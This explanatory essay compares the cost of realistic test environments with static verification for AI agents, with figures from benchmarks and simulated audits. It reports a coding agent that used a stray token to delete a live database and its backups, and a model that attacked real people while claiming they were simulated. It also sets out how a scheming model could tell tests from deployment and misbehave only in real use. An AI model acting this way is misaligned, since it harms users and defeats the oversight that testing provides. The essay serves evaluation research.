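# The cost of realistic test environments and of static verification for learned systems

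## What are the two ways of checking a learned system, and what counts as their cost?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from trained weights, which are numbers that a training process adjusts until the program's outputs are good enough. It can be a neural network alone or a network together with the software around it, such as a coding agent, in which a language model can read files, run commands and call outside services for a user. Nobody writes down the rules a learned system follows, so engineers cannot check it by reading them. They can instead run it in a test environment, which is the set of files, tools, users and messages, real or simulated, that the system works with while people observe it. They can also use static verification, which means proving from the weights, without running the system, that it has some property for every input in a stated region.

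*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes two toy networks on which both methods can be tried. Each has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Both are ReLU networks, so each hidden unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The first network uses only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights like 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so after three tests it looks as if it computes the maximum with slight errors.

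The network does not compute the maximum of its two inputs. Its hidden units never go below zero, and it multiplies them by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and then adds 0.07, so its output is always at least 0.07. Given −5 and −3, it returns 0.07 instead of −3. The three tests did not reveal this because they happened to use positive numbers. The argument from the weights covers infinitely many inputs in two lines, but only because the network has three hidden units and the property is simple arithmetic.

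### An agent that must never delete backups

Suppose the system is a coding agent and the requirement is that it never delete a user's backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a similar case from 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working for the small software company PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of the product where developers try out changes. After running into a credential problem, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS's founder said that it also erased the backups, despite explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Railway later restored the data.

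A test for this failure would recreate the situation. The tester writes a code repository with a broken credential, leaves a token in another file, and replaces the cloud provider with a stand-in that records every call and destroys nothing. The agent gets an ordinary task. Afterwards the tester searches the log for deletions, resets everything, varies the details and runs it again. One deletion shows that the agent can fail, but even a hundred runs without one don't show what it would do in situations the tester didn't stage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

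A proof would have to state the requirement for all situations at once. The PocketOS agent might well have satisfied the obvious version, which is that for every input in the region, the agent never outputs a command to delete a backup. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent called a function named `volumeDelete`, and an old pathway in Railway's interface then cascaded the deletion so that the backups looked unavailable too. The command didn't mention backups, and its effect on them depended on Railway's software, which is not part of the agent's weights.

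So the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. Dalrymple and colleagues write that without one, a verifier can establish only how inputs relate to outputs, but people usually care about how inputs relate to outcomes.

### When the model can tell a test from real use

Testing assumes that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment, where the system's actions have real effects, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) spells out. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, puts that assumption in doubt. If the agent notices that the whole repository dates from this morning, infers that someone is watching, and leaves the backups alone for that reason, its clean runs are evidence about how it behaves when watched. A test can also overstate the danger. Li, Ochwang'i and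 colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Li and colleagues measure awareness as a capability and set aside the propensity to act on it, which they consider much harder to measure. All 12 models they studied distinguished test transcripts from deployment transcripts well above chance. Test results would still be valid for a model that could tell the difference but never let it affect its actions. However, a tester who sees only the model's behaviour under test cannot easily confirm that it never does.

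A test can still be representative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates awareness that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the environment around it. For example, a request to reorganise a company's only backups might look like a likely test to a model wherever it appears. If real users send such requests equally often, the same suspicion arises in deployment and the test remains representative. Problems arise when the test differs from deployment, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that small, subtle differences can be enough. A test can also be convincing but irrelevant. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that takes the test for real use and still acts differently once deployed, because the test modelled a different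 job from the one it ended up doing.

Deployment awareness is the ability to recognise real use as real use. It sounds like the same thing, but a model can have either without the other. The essay *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* writes the two as probabilities, given some observation *o*:

- evaluation awareness: P(test | *o*) ≈ 1, because P(*o* | deployment) ≈ 0;
- deployment awareness: P(deployment | *o*) ≈ 1, because P(*o* | test) ≈ 0.

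The backup agent might never recognize a test, yet recognize one real job in a hundred because it contains years of consistent project history and live customer payments that no tester would have fabricated. If the agent had a goal that deleting backups would serve, it could behave well by default, delete backups only in those jobs, and pass every test. If it instead misbehaved whenever it did not recognize a test, it would fail the first test it missed. Evaluation awareness therefore has to be nearly perfect to defeat testing by itself, while deployment awareness can do so even if it is rare, provided that some of the rare cases matter.

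All of this assumes an agent that plans around being tested. But according to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS agent just treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. A fairly crude test could catch that kind of mistake if someone thought to set it up.

A commenter on the essay doubts that the second term, deployment awareness, is needed. Developers monitor deployed models and may retrain them on what they find, so a strategic model's behaviour would depend less on whether it was in "deployment" than on whether it could get away with a particular action. It might, for instance, act on a belief that a certain client's data goes unlogged, and measuring whether the model thinks it is in deployment would not reveal that. The objection is a good one about strategy, but the distinction is still useful for counting costs because the remedies differ. Testers can reduce evaluation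 awareness by removing the signs that give a test away. To reduce deployment awareness, the tester has to reproduce whatever makes real use recognisable, or the developer has to remove it from real use.

### What a proof has to contain

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard verification procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it doesn't, the verifier usually gives a counterexample. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the basic claim as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", and engineers add a description of the environment to make their assumptions explicit.

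The specification is the exact mathematical statement of the property. Some properties have a neat specification. For example, an image classifier is robust on a set of images R if, for every image *x* in R and every *x′* whose pixel values differ from those of *x* by at most ε in total, the network puts both in the same class. There is no such specification for recognising dogs correctly, and Bollig remarks that if people could write one, they would probably not need the network. The backup requirement is harder to specify than robustness but easier than recognising dogs. "Never calls `volumeDelete`" is exact, but it is too narrow and would also forbid harmless deletions. "Every backup that existed before the session exists after it" is better, though someone must still decide whether a forgotten folder of old copies is a backup, and what to do about schedules set to delete expired backups.

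A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case it accepts. For example, Bollig's maximum network computes r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂) − r(−x₂), where r(z) is the larger of z and zero. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. A quick verifier might try to prove this property by bounding each term separately. The first term is at most 1, the second is at most 1 and the third is 0, so the output is at most 2. The verifier is sound because its bounds are correct, but it is incomplete because a bound of 2 is too loose to settle the property and it has to return "unknown".

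Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding the output in each until all are settled. If x₁ is at least x₂, the expression reduces to x₁, and otherwise it reduces to x₂, both of which are at most 1. This proof requires checking two cases, but a network with many hidden units has many more places to split and can require many more.

In general, such computations can be NP-hard or undecidable. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method that works on all instances of an NP-hard problem, though many instances may be easy. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers correctly on every instance, however much time or computing power it has, though a narrower version of the problem may well be decidable.

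### The parts of each cost

The first cost of testing is building the environment: the repository, the stand-in for the cloud provider, and the rule for determining from the log whether a backup was lost. Making the environment convincing is a separate cost. A repository of a dozen files is enough to see whether the agent deletes something, but perhaps not enough to pass for a company's real work. One measure of how convincing a test looks is the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than a deployment transcript; at 50%, the model cannot tell them apart. Vojta, in *if this were a test how much would it cost*, conjectures that important tasks are expensive to fake because they involve so much real information, and concedes that a proof would need a rigorous notion of task complexity that does not yet exist.

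Running a test enough times also takes computing time, and often people's time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for agents that act in the physical world, cites an embedded-software benchmark whose full evaluation took about 100 hours of validation with a person in the loop. The number of runs depends partly on the test's design. The survey describes a sequential method that stops once there is enough evidence. It used 598 trials on a simulated suite where a fixed plan uses 2,000. The survey also finds that benchmarks widely report success rates but report costs much less consistently, which limits how precise any comparison can be.

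For verification, someone first has to write the specification, which takes skill even for conventional software. *Sciduction* (2012) observes that in industrial practice specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent. Modelling the system's surroundings can take longer. The same paper puts the effort for a timing or power model of a relatively simple microcontroller at several months of mostly manual work, and notes that a wrong environment model lets bugs through. A deliberately broad model, one that allows more behaviour than can really occur, avoids this problem, but for a car in city traffic Seshia and colleagues expect it to produce so many spurious bug reports that the process becomes useless. Models also go out of date. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion stays reversible for 48 hours, and anyone with a world model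 of the old behaviour would have had to revise it.

The last part of the cost of static verification is the processor time and memory needed to compute the proof. Changing the weights requires computing the proof again, just as it requires running the tests again.

Some of this work overlaps, since building a test environment and writing a world model both require describing the agent's surroundings. Testing needs one concrete instance of those surroundings at a time, and each has to look real to the agent. Verification needs a description that covers every instance, but it doesn't have to convince the agent.

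Calling the two costs asymmetric can refer to their totals or to how they grow. The totals are the staff hours and computing bills for checking a given agent once by each method. Both costs can grow as agents become more capable. A more capable agent notices more flaws in a staged environment and works in richer surroundings, so a realistic test is harder to build. It may also have a larger network and a wider range of actions, both of which make the proof larger. Today's totals are therefore a poor guide to later ones, whichever cost rises faster.

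The asymmetry between testing and proof may instead lie in what each establishes. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles of safe driving lets one conclude that a vehicle probably fails less than once in a million miles in the same conditions. That conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers start to treat such vehicles more aggressively. A proof covers situations that nobody thought to test, but only as far as its world model is right. They give a formula for this limit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a property proved over those steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of one in a thousand per step and a session of a thousand steps, a flawless proof that the agent leaves the backups intact guarantees only about a 37% probability that it will do so in reality.

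## Why is a convincing test environment expensive to build?

A tester could probably stage the PocketOS failure in a day or two. An agent that plans around tests is harder to test than one that blunders, because it can consider how much work the scene would have taken to fake. In their essay on that question, Vojta and Tomáš conclude that good results before release give no assurance about what such an agent will do when it meets a real opportunity.

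### The argument from cost

The two authors assume a model that could cause serious harm, has goals its developers would object to, plans ahead, and knows roughly how companies train, test and deploy models. They ask whether tests would catch such a model, without claiming that one is likely.

Such a model would wait for strong evidence that an opportunity is real. If faking the situation would cost more than any likely evaluator would spend, it is probably real. A message offering the model control of a country's nuclear arsenal takes a minute to type, so the model should treat it as a test even in the unlikely case that it is genuine. Running a model through a published benchmark costs perhaps a few hundred dollars. But if a government set the model to spy on another country, with unrestricted internet access and a free choice of targets, faking the situation would require consistent content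 wherever the model looked, including private documents and working passwords.

The estimated cost depends on who is running the test. Google DeepMind already has its own internal research records, which an academic can't fabricate. A model that sees a large, consistent body of these records can rule out most evaluators as the source, but not the company itself. The argument therefore applies more strongly to outside testers than to a developer that tests models on its own work, the countermeasure the two authors find most promising.

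Vojta and Tomáš expect powerful models to eventually face situations that are expensive to fake, because developers build such models to use them, for instance in their own AI research. This expectation rests on the conjecture that important tasks are expensive to fake. Vojta and Tomáš have no formal measure of a task's complexity, so they can't show how the cost of a test grows with it.

*Entanglement between an AI and its environment*, a follow-up essay, sketches what such a measure might capture. It loosely defines a task's minimum entanglement as the least information about the surroundings with which any solver could do the task to a given standard. A robot playing chess in a room sees the furniture and its opponent's face, but a program that receives only the moves can play just as well. A program that starts afresh every turn needs only the current position, and with less than that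 it can't give useful advice. The minimum also depends on the standard. Adding up a project's expenses exactly requires every amount, but if an error of $1,000 is acceptable, amounts rounded to the nearest hundred may be enough.

Anyone who really wants a task done will supply at least this minimum, so a test that supplies less looks odd. A convincing test therefore costs at least as much as producing that information, which for some tasks is little. Holiday recommendations need only a country, a season and a liking for hiking, with the rest left vague, whereas a tax return needs every invoice. Some important problems also need little information about the solver's surroundings, and the essay gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. It lists curing cancer, geopolitical decisions and AI research inside a company as expensive to test convincingly, but this too is a guess. As a stopgap, it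 proposes measuring dollars or person-hours, and comparing the effort people put into setting up real uses of AI with the effort they put into tests.

One weakness of the conjecture is that an environment can contain a lot of information without taking much work to build. For example, an open-source project has years of consistent history that a tester can copy for free. Information takes a lot of work to produce when it has to be private or differ from what the model saw in training.

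Giving the model less information would make tests cheaper, but it would also make the deployed system less useful. The restriction has to apply in deployment as well as in tests, because otherwise the model could recognize real use from something like internet access. A developer could cut off access altogether, refuse some requests everywhere, lower a deployed camera's resolution to one that testers can fake, or provide facts only when a job requires them. The two authors think some of these restrictions are worth trying, but they doubt that any will work where the stakes are highest, because nobody can run a company without knowing about it. They also expect that people under time pressure would give the model whatever it requested.

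In the follow-up essay's terms, developers can reduce the information a model receives to the minimum its task requires, but no further. Models currently receive far more than that. Longer context windows, web search, persistent memory and connections to email and code repositories have increased the information available to a deployed model. Some of it is probably unnecessary for the task, and removing it would be a fairly inexpensive way to reduce the cost of testing.

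### How many facts have to agree

The facts in a fake environment also have to agree with one another. If the staged repository contains a change that corrects customers' invoices, it also needs a customer's complaint, an invoice with the wrong total, a ticket assigning the work, and a programmer who wasn't on holiday the week the change was made. Among *n* facts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 facts give 4,950 pairs that must agree, and 1,000 facts give 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Some contradictions appear only among three facts, as when a net price, a tax and a total all look plausible but don't add up. A hundred facts contain 161,700 triples, and a thousand contain about 166 million.

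These counts are upper limits, because most pairs of facts in a company are unrelated, like the programmer's holiday and the colour of the logo, and don't need to be checked against each other. By the follow-up essay's estimate, cost grows at least in proportion to the number of invented facts, and probably faster. Nobody has measured where real jobs fall between linear and quadratic growth.

Small errors also add up. Suppose a test contains 500 details, each with an independent 1% chance of revealing that it is a test. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. To bring that down to 5%, the tester would have to cut the error rate per detail to about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Doubling the number of details would halve the permitted error rate. The 1% is only an illustration, as no builder has published such a rate.

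The assumption that details fail independently is also wrong, mostly in ways that help the tester. Testers produce details in batches, with one script generating all the invoices, for example. If the 500 details come in 50 batches of ten that pass or fail together, the chance of at least one failure drops to 39.5%. With five batches of 100, it is about 5%. But a flaw in a script affects everything the script produces, which makes the flaw easier to notice, and it will recur in the next test built the same way.

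The agent also reads only part of the environment. If it looks at 50 independent details out of 500, the chance that at least one of them reveals the test is again 39.5%. But the tester must still make all 500 convincing unless they know in advance which 50 the agent will read. An agent that suspects a test can check the details most likely to be wrong, which makes it more likely to detect the test than if it chose details at random.

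A single mistake may not reveal that an environment is a test. In an earlier version of the essay, Vojta claimed that the model needs to find only one inconsistency. The later version requires a handful of oddities that are implausible together, which is more reasonable because real companies' records are full of mistakes. If a tester invents 500 details, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, they should expect five errors on average. The chance of at least five errors is 56%, and of at least ten about 3%. Whether the model recognizes the test therefore depends heavily on how many oddities it expects in real work.

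The paper argues against adding errors to real deployments so that oddities no longer point to a test. Developers can reproduce only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and they can't corrupt information that the job depends on. The model could then focus on that information to tell tests from real deployments.

A commenter on the essay proposes a way to build the environment with less work. The tester could generate it on demand as the agent explores, and roll the episode back whenever the agent leaves the prepared path or notices a contradiction. The tester would then have to create only the facts the agent looks at, and could correct mistakes after they occur.

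Vojta accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it would be cheap for something as complex as an apparent chance to take over. A capable model would keep noticing flaws, so the tester would have to roll back often. When a flaw contradicted events from much earlier, the tester would have to discard most of the episode. At some point it would be easier to build the parts of the environment properly, one at a time, and then connect them. Neither side gives cost figures. The proposal also requires the tester to detect the agent's suspicions, and an agent that kept them to itself would never trigger a rollback.

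The same commenter points out that someone in 2032, with far better programming tools, could test a model whose training data ends in 2026. The model couldn't rule this out by estimating 2026 prices. Vojta agrees that such tests are worth running. But they would do little to deter a model that expects to succeed when it acts on a real opportunity in 2028, because the test would happen only if the model failed. The result would also arrive years after the developer decided to release the model.

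Testers could instead ask the model for help. They would explain that tests are necessary and that realistic ones are expensive. They would then ask the model to gather no more information and examine its surroundings no more closely than the task requires, not to try to determine whether it is in a test, and to tell them if it becomes sure by accident. They would treat violations as a sign of misalignment. If the model complied, they would have to get far fewer details right.

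The two authors see merit in this method, but some tasks reveal so much that even a well-behaved model would become sure it was being tested, and its reports would then indicate nothing about its goals. Developers also don't know how to make models follow such instructions reliably, and a company with money at stake may dismiss the warnings. Compliance is hardest to trust in a strategic model, so the method saves the most money on the models that least need the expensive test.

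### A test must be harmless

Some of the difference between a test and deployment remains however much the tester spends. A tester can't give an untrusted agent access to a real company's backups to see whether it deletes them. But a useful deployment has to let the agent affect the world, which gives it at least some ability to do harm. Researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift, and it gives a model one more way to recognise deployment.

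The shift means that the tester has more to build. Everything the agent can affect needs a stand-in that responds like the real thing and prevents any effect outside the test. The backup test needs only one, for the cloud provider. If the agent can also write to customers and pay suppliers, the tester needs simulated customers who reply and a simulated bank whose statement shows the payment the next day. A longer session requires more of these responses, and each must be consistent with what the agent did earlier. Vojta and Tomáš add that an agent might deliberately try something no ordinary evaluator could allow in reality, such as sending spam. The tester would then have to invent the consequences.

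The shift between testing and deployment also makes it hard to know when to stop spending on realism. To measure how closely a test resembles deployment for a new model, testers would have to observe the model in deployment, but the test is supposed to inform the decision to deploy it. They can instead stage a pretend test and a pretend deployment and see whether the model can tell them apart. Because both are harmless, though, a model could correctly recognize both as tests and still behave differently in real use.

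The size of the shift depends on the job. If a person reviewed every action before it took effect, deployment would be almost as harmless as a test, but the operator would have to pay for the reviews. A system that only answers questions has few direct effects that a test would need to imitate. A commenter on the essay who researches such tests reports that realistic chat tests are much easier to make than realistic tests of agents, and that agents working through text are easier to test realistically than agents using the internet or a computer screen.

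### What hand-built environments have cost

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months building *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks for agents on a desktop computer with ordinary programs such as a browser, a mail client and a spreadsheet. The 268 tasks that involve a single program took 650 hours, or 2.4 hours each, and the 101 that involve several took 750 hours, or 7.4 hours each. The other 400 hours went on double-checking. Tasks that involve several programs therefore took about three times as long, as one would expect if making facts agree with each other is what takes time. However, the team adapted 84 of the 369 tasks from older benchmarks, which may distort the comparison. Preparing the starting state took about one hour per task, and writing and checking the code that determines whether the agent succeeded took about two.

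*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat. Twenty students, engineers and project managers took about 3,000 hours to create the 175 tasks. They saved work by installing open-source programs, importing data from real software projects, and having a language model play the agent's colleagues. Running the best model tested was cheap in comparison, at about $4.20 per task, or $735 for the whole set.

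*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of the three and had the largest team. Thirty graduate students wrote its 300 tasks for desktop computers, phones and the web, spending about 2,400 hours on annotation and 400 on double-checking. The team also built 18 applications, including ones for banking, shopping and food delivery, because live commercial services require real accounts and don't return to a fixed starting state. These applications support 180 of the 300 tasks.

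| Builders | Tasks | People | Person-hours | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld* | 369 | 9 | about 1,800 | 4.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 175 | 20 | about 3,000 | 17.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | 300 | 30 | about 2,800 | 9.3 |

All three teams wanted environments in which an agent could work and a program could grade it, and they weren't trying to deceive the agent. The fictional employer in *TheAgentCompany*, for example, is called TheAgentCompany. The hours they report are therefore closer to a lower limit for a convincing environment than to an estimate of its cost. They are also small, since three thousand hours is about a year and a half of one person's work. If a convincing version took a hundred times as long, it would need 150 person-years, which a large AI developer could afford for a few important jobs but hardly for every job its models do. The argument from cost depends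 heavily on whether the true factor is ten, a hundred or ten thousand, and these papers don't contain enough evidence to determine it.

Fewer sources give a price in money. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the typical price of an imitation website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent. Two hundred would cost about $4 million. A company can reuse a training site for later models, but a site for testing how a model behaves when it believes the work is real may lose its value once it has appeared in the model's training.

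Richer environments need more such sites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has only 108 tasks, but the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. The tasks use 31 imitation web services, which alone would cost $620,000 at the price SemiAnalysis gives. Annotators also arranged each task's files, accounts and messages by hand around one user profile so that identifiers, dates and amounts agree across sources, which is the consistency work counted in the arithmetic above.

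*APEX-Agents* (2026) uses professional projects in banking, consulting and law, and describes a different way to get records that agree. Experts carried out a made-up project together in roles such as partner and analyst, with one playing the customer. They sent the emails, did the research and revised the spreadsheets, so the records agree because people did the work that the records describe. The method produced 33 such worlds, and each one took the time of several professionals.

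However, even an expert may build an unrepresentative environment. *WorkWorlds* (2026) notes that two experts may build substantially different environments for the same task, and recommends checking how agents' scores change when someone else builds the environment. A tester who followed this advice would pay for at least two environments and use the second mainly to check how far to trust the first.

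Grading can take more work than building. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people spent over 5,000 hours labelling agents' individual steps on 305 tasks. That is about 16 hours per task, and more in total than any team in the table spent on construction. Some work also has to be repeated. Shen and colleagues plan to release new sets of 300 tasks because agents get better at the old ones, and those tasks may leak into training data.

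Cyber ranges, which are networks of machines where an agent can attempt an attack without harming anyone, need scarcer skills. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) says that evaluators previously used simpler puzzles, with at best a handful of Linux containers that could all connect to one another. A realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between its parts, and monitoring that can detect the attacker. The institute runs full virtual machines on its own servers to meet these requirements. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which Ghanem considers a better use of their time. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, built eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total, or about 20 per range.

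### Environments that AI builds

These hours would matter less if AI could build the environments. A language model quickly proposed many tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*, but the proposals had three recurring faults: unrealistic input files, shallow sequences of unrelated operations, and scoring that an agent could satisfy without doing the job. They served only as a source of ideas. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks, and they also built the files and wrote the scoring.

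Other builders use code to keep records consistent. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a commercial product that generates a company as a network of entities and their relations, then imitates business software, such as Zendesk for customer support, on top of that network. Nobody has to compare a customer's entries across systems, because they all come from the same network. The generator in *AutoBuddy* (2026) uses a language model to expand a short specification into a company profile, and code to work out the correct outcome of each event. It rejects the whole company if a task refers to a document that it can't match to an exact version and its underlying data.

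Once the developer has written the rules, the number of records can grow without a matching increase in manual checks. But these rules cover identifiers, dates and amounts, and don't ensure that two colleagues' messages sound as if they had worked together for five years. A mistaken rule also produces the same mistake in every company the generator makes.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed figures for AI-built environments. It uses AI agents to assemble cyber ranges from existing components. The agents first attacked 257 vulnerable programs one at a time, succeeded against 239, and recorded what each successful attack required and what access it gave. The system then checked 23,789 ways of placing these programs in a network so that one break-in would lead to the next, and rejected 92.3% as impossible. It deployed the remaining 1,840, and an agent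 attempted the full attack in each. The 1,148 networks where the attack succeeded became the finished set.

Setting up a candidate and completing the first attempt took 16.2 minutes on average. All 1,840 candidates took about 500 hours of machine time, or 26 minutes per finished range, not counting the initial attacks on single programs or any later retries. No expert designed or labelled individual ranges. Even counting the work of building the system, each environment took far less human labour than those in any of the hand-built sets.

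The price is low partly because the ranges share so much. The 1,148 ranges contain 287 different attack routes, each in four sizes of network, and all derive from five templates. An implausible feature in one template could therefore appear in hundreds of ranges. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the attacks work, and found that 97.3% of a random sample of 150 ranges preserved the original vulnerability's behaviour. This doesn't show whether an agent would take the network for a real company's. Ghanem complains that generated ranges lose the coherent story of a real network, in which a document on one machine might reveal something about the design of another part, and an attack can succeed whether or not that story is there.

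Checking that everything runs is not enough, even for the more modest aim. In a sample of 200 candidate environments, 190 passed the checks on their machines and services, but the complete attack worked in only 120, sometimes after retries. Without trying the complete attack, the builders would have accepted 70 environments in which nobody had shown the task to be possible.

Adding machines to make a test network look real also makes every run more expensive. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the networks from about 7 visible machines to about 50 and left the attack route unchanged, the agents they tested made 51 to 74% more tool calls and took 71 to 84% longer.

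## How realistic are simulated test environments, and what does more realism cost?

A tester can also have a language model invent the environment while the agent works in it, instead of building it in advance, much as the commenter on Vojta's essay proposed. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works this way. An ordinary Petri audit costs around a dollar, and developers report the results in the system cards they publish with new models. The audit is good value only if the tested model behaves as it would in deployment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models can tell these audits from real use, and what it costs to make that harder.

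### How a simulated audit works

Petri uses language models as an auditor, a target and a judge. The target is the model under test. The auditor receives a seed instruction, a short description of the behaviour to test, and writes everything the target sees: the system prompt, the user's messages, the list of tools and the results those tools return. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it on 40 dimensions, including how concerning the target's behaviour was.

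In a Petri version of the backup test, the seed instruction might specify the broken credential and the stray access token. The auditor writes the user's request and makes up any file lists or file contents the target asks for. If the target calls `volumeDelete`, the auditor returns a message confirming the deletion, although no volume ever existed. This avoids most of the building work and all of the danger, but the auditor has to keep each invention consistent with the earlier ones.

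Petri normally lets the auditor roll the conversation back and try another approach. Ahlqvist and colleagues switched this off so that each audit would produce a single transcript, and limited audits to 30 auditor turns. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and 149 of the 181 seed instructions that came with Petri 2.0. Petri 2.0 also introduced a realism filter, in which a model scores each auditor action for realism against detailed instructions and requests a revision if the score is too low.

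### Measuring whether the target noticed

The simplest measure is verbalised evaluation awareness, which is how openly the target states in its answers or visible reasoning that it is in a test. This is a lower bound, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* looked for this unstated awareness in six open-weight models. In every model, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test item scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The classifier's result doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were in a test, because the classifier may have detected some other difference between honesty-test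 questions and ordinary chat.

Ahlqvist and colleagues calculate the realism win rate by having an instance of the target model rank pairs of transcripts, so a rate of 10% means that it correctly identified the test in 90% of pairs. This detection rate is probably closer to an upper bound on the model's awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The model also has a real transcript to compare with here, which it doesn't have in the middle of a job. This argument depends on the model answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

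The lower bound isn't strict either. Counting a model's statements that it is in a simulation can overstate how much it has actually detected, because such a statement may be an excuse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) staged simulated replications in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

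### How well current models recognise tests

EvalDetectBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers more than Petri audits, with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the purpose was to get something useful or to assess the model. They reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. An AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a win rate of about 11%, although the models scored transcripts one at a time rather than in pairs.

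The newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The three Anthropic models scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89, the three from OpenAI 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, and the two from Google 0.76 and 0.87. The oldest Anthropic model was also the smallest, so that family's improvement reflects size as well as date. Some of the differences are no larger than the possible measurement error. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing them for each, lowered scores by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the replies in a deployment transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, when it should have explained none.

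Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness inside a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit, and a judge scored whether an internal sense of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little information about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

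### Refining each step of the audit

Ahlqvist and colleagues' first method, critique refinement, spends more computing time on every action the auditor takes:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. An instance of the target model reads the conversation so far and the draft, and writes a critique explaining how to make the draft look more like real use.
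3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another instance of the target model compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like deployment. The next critique addresses the winner.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the winning version goes into the audit, and the auditor continues without the discarded drafts in its context.

The main version of the method starts with four drafts, refines each twice, and then runs a knockout between the winning version of each draft. A single turn takes 32 calls (12 to the auditor, 8 for critiques, 11 for comparisons and one for the target's reply), compared with two in plain Petri.

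The target model serves as the critic so that its own judgments, rather than a tester's assumptions, determine what counts as realistic. The target therefore helps write its own test, which gives a scheming model a chance to sabotage the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of sabotage, but they didn't investigate the possibility.

| Target | Win rate, plain | Win rate, refined | Cost per audit, plain | Cost per audit, refined | Cost multiple |
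|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 | 29 |

The costs are averages over a subset of 50 seed instructions, and they assume efficient reuse of text that many calls share. The team's program reused this text inefficiently, so the team paid more, up to $79 per audit for Opus 4.8. To reduce costs, they suggest refining only a few crucial turns and stopping once a draft is realistic enough, but they didn't try either.

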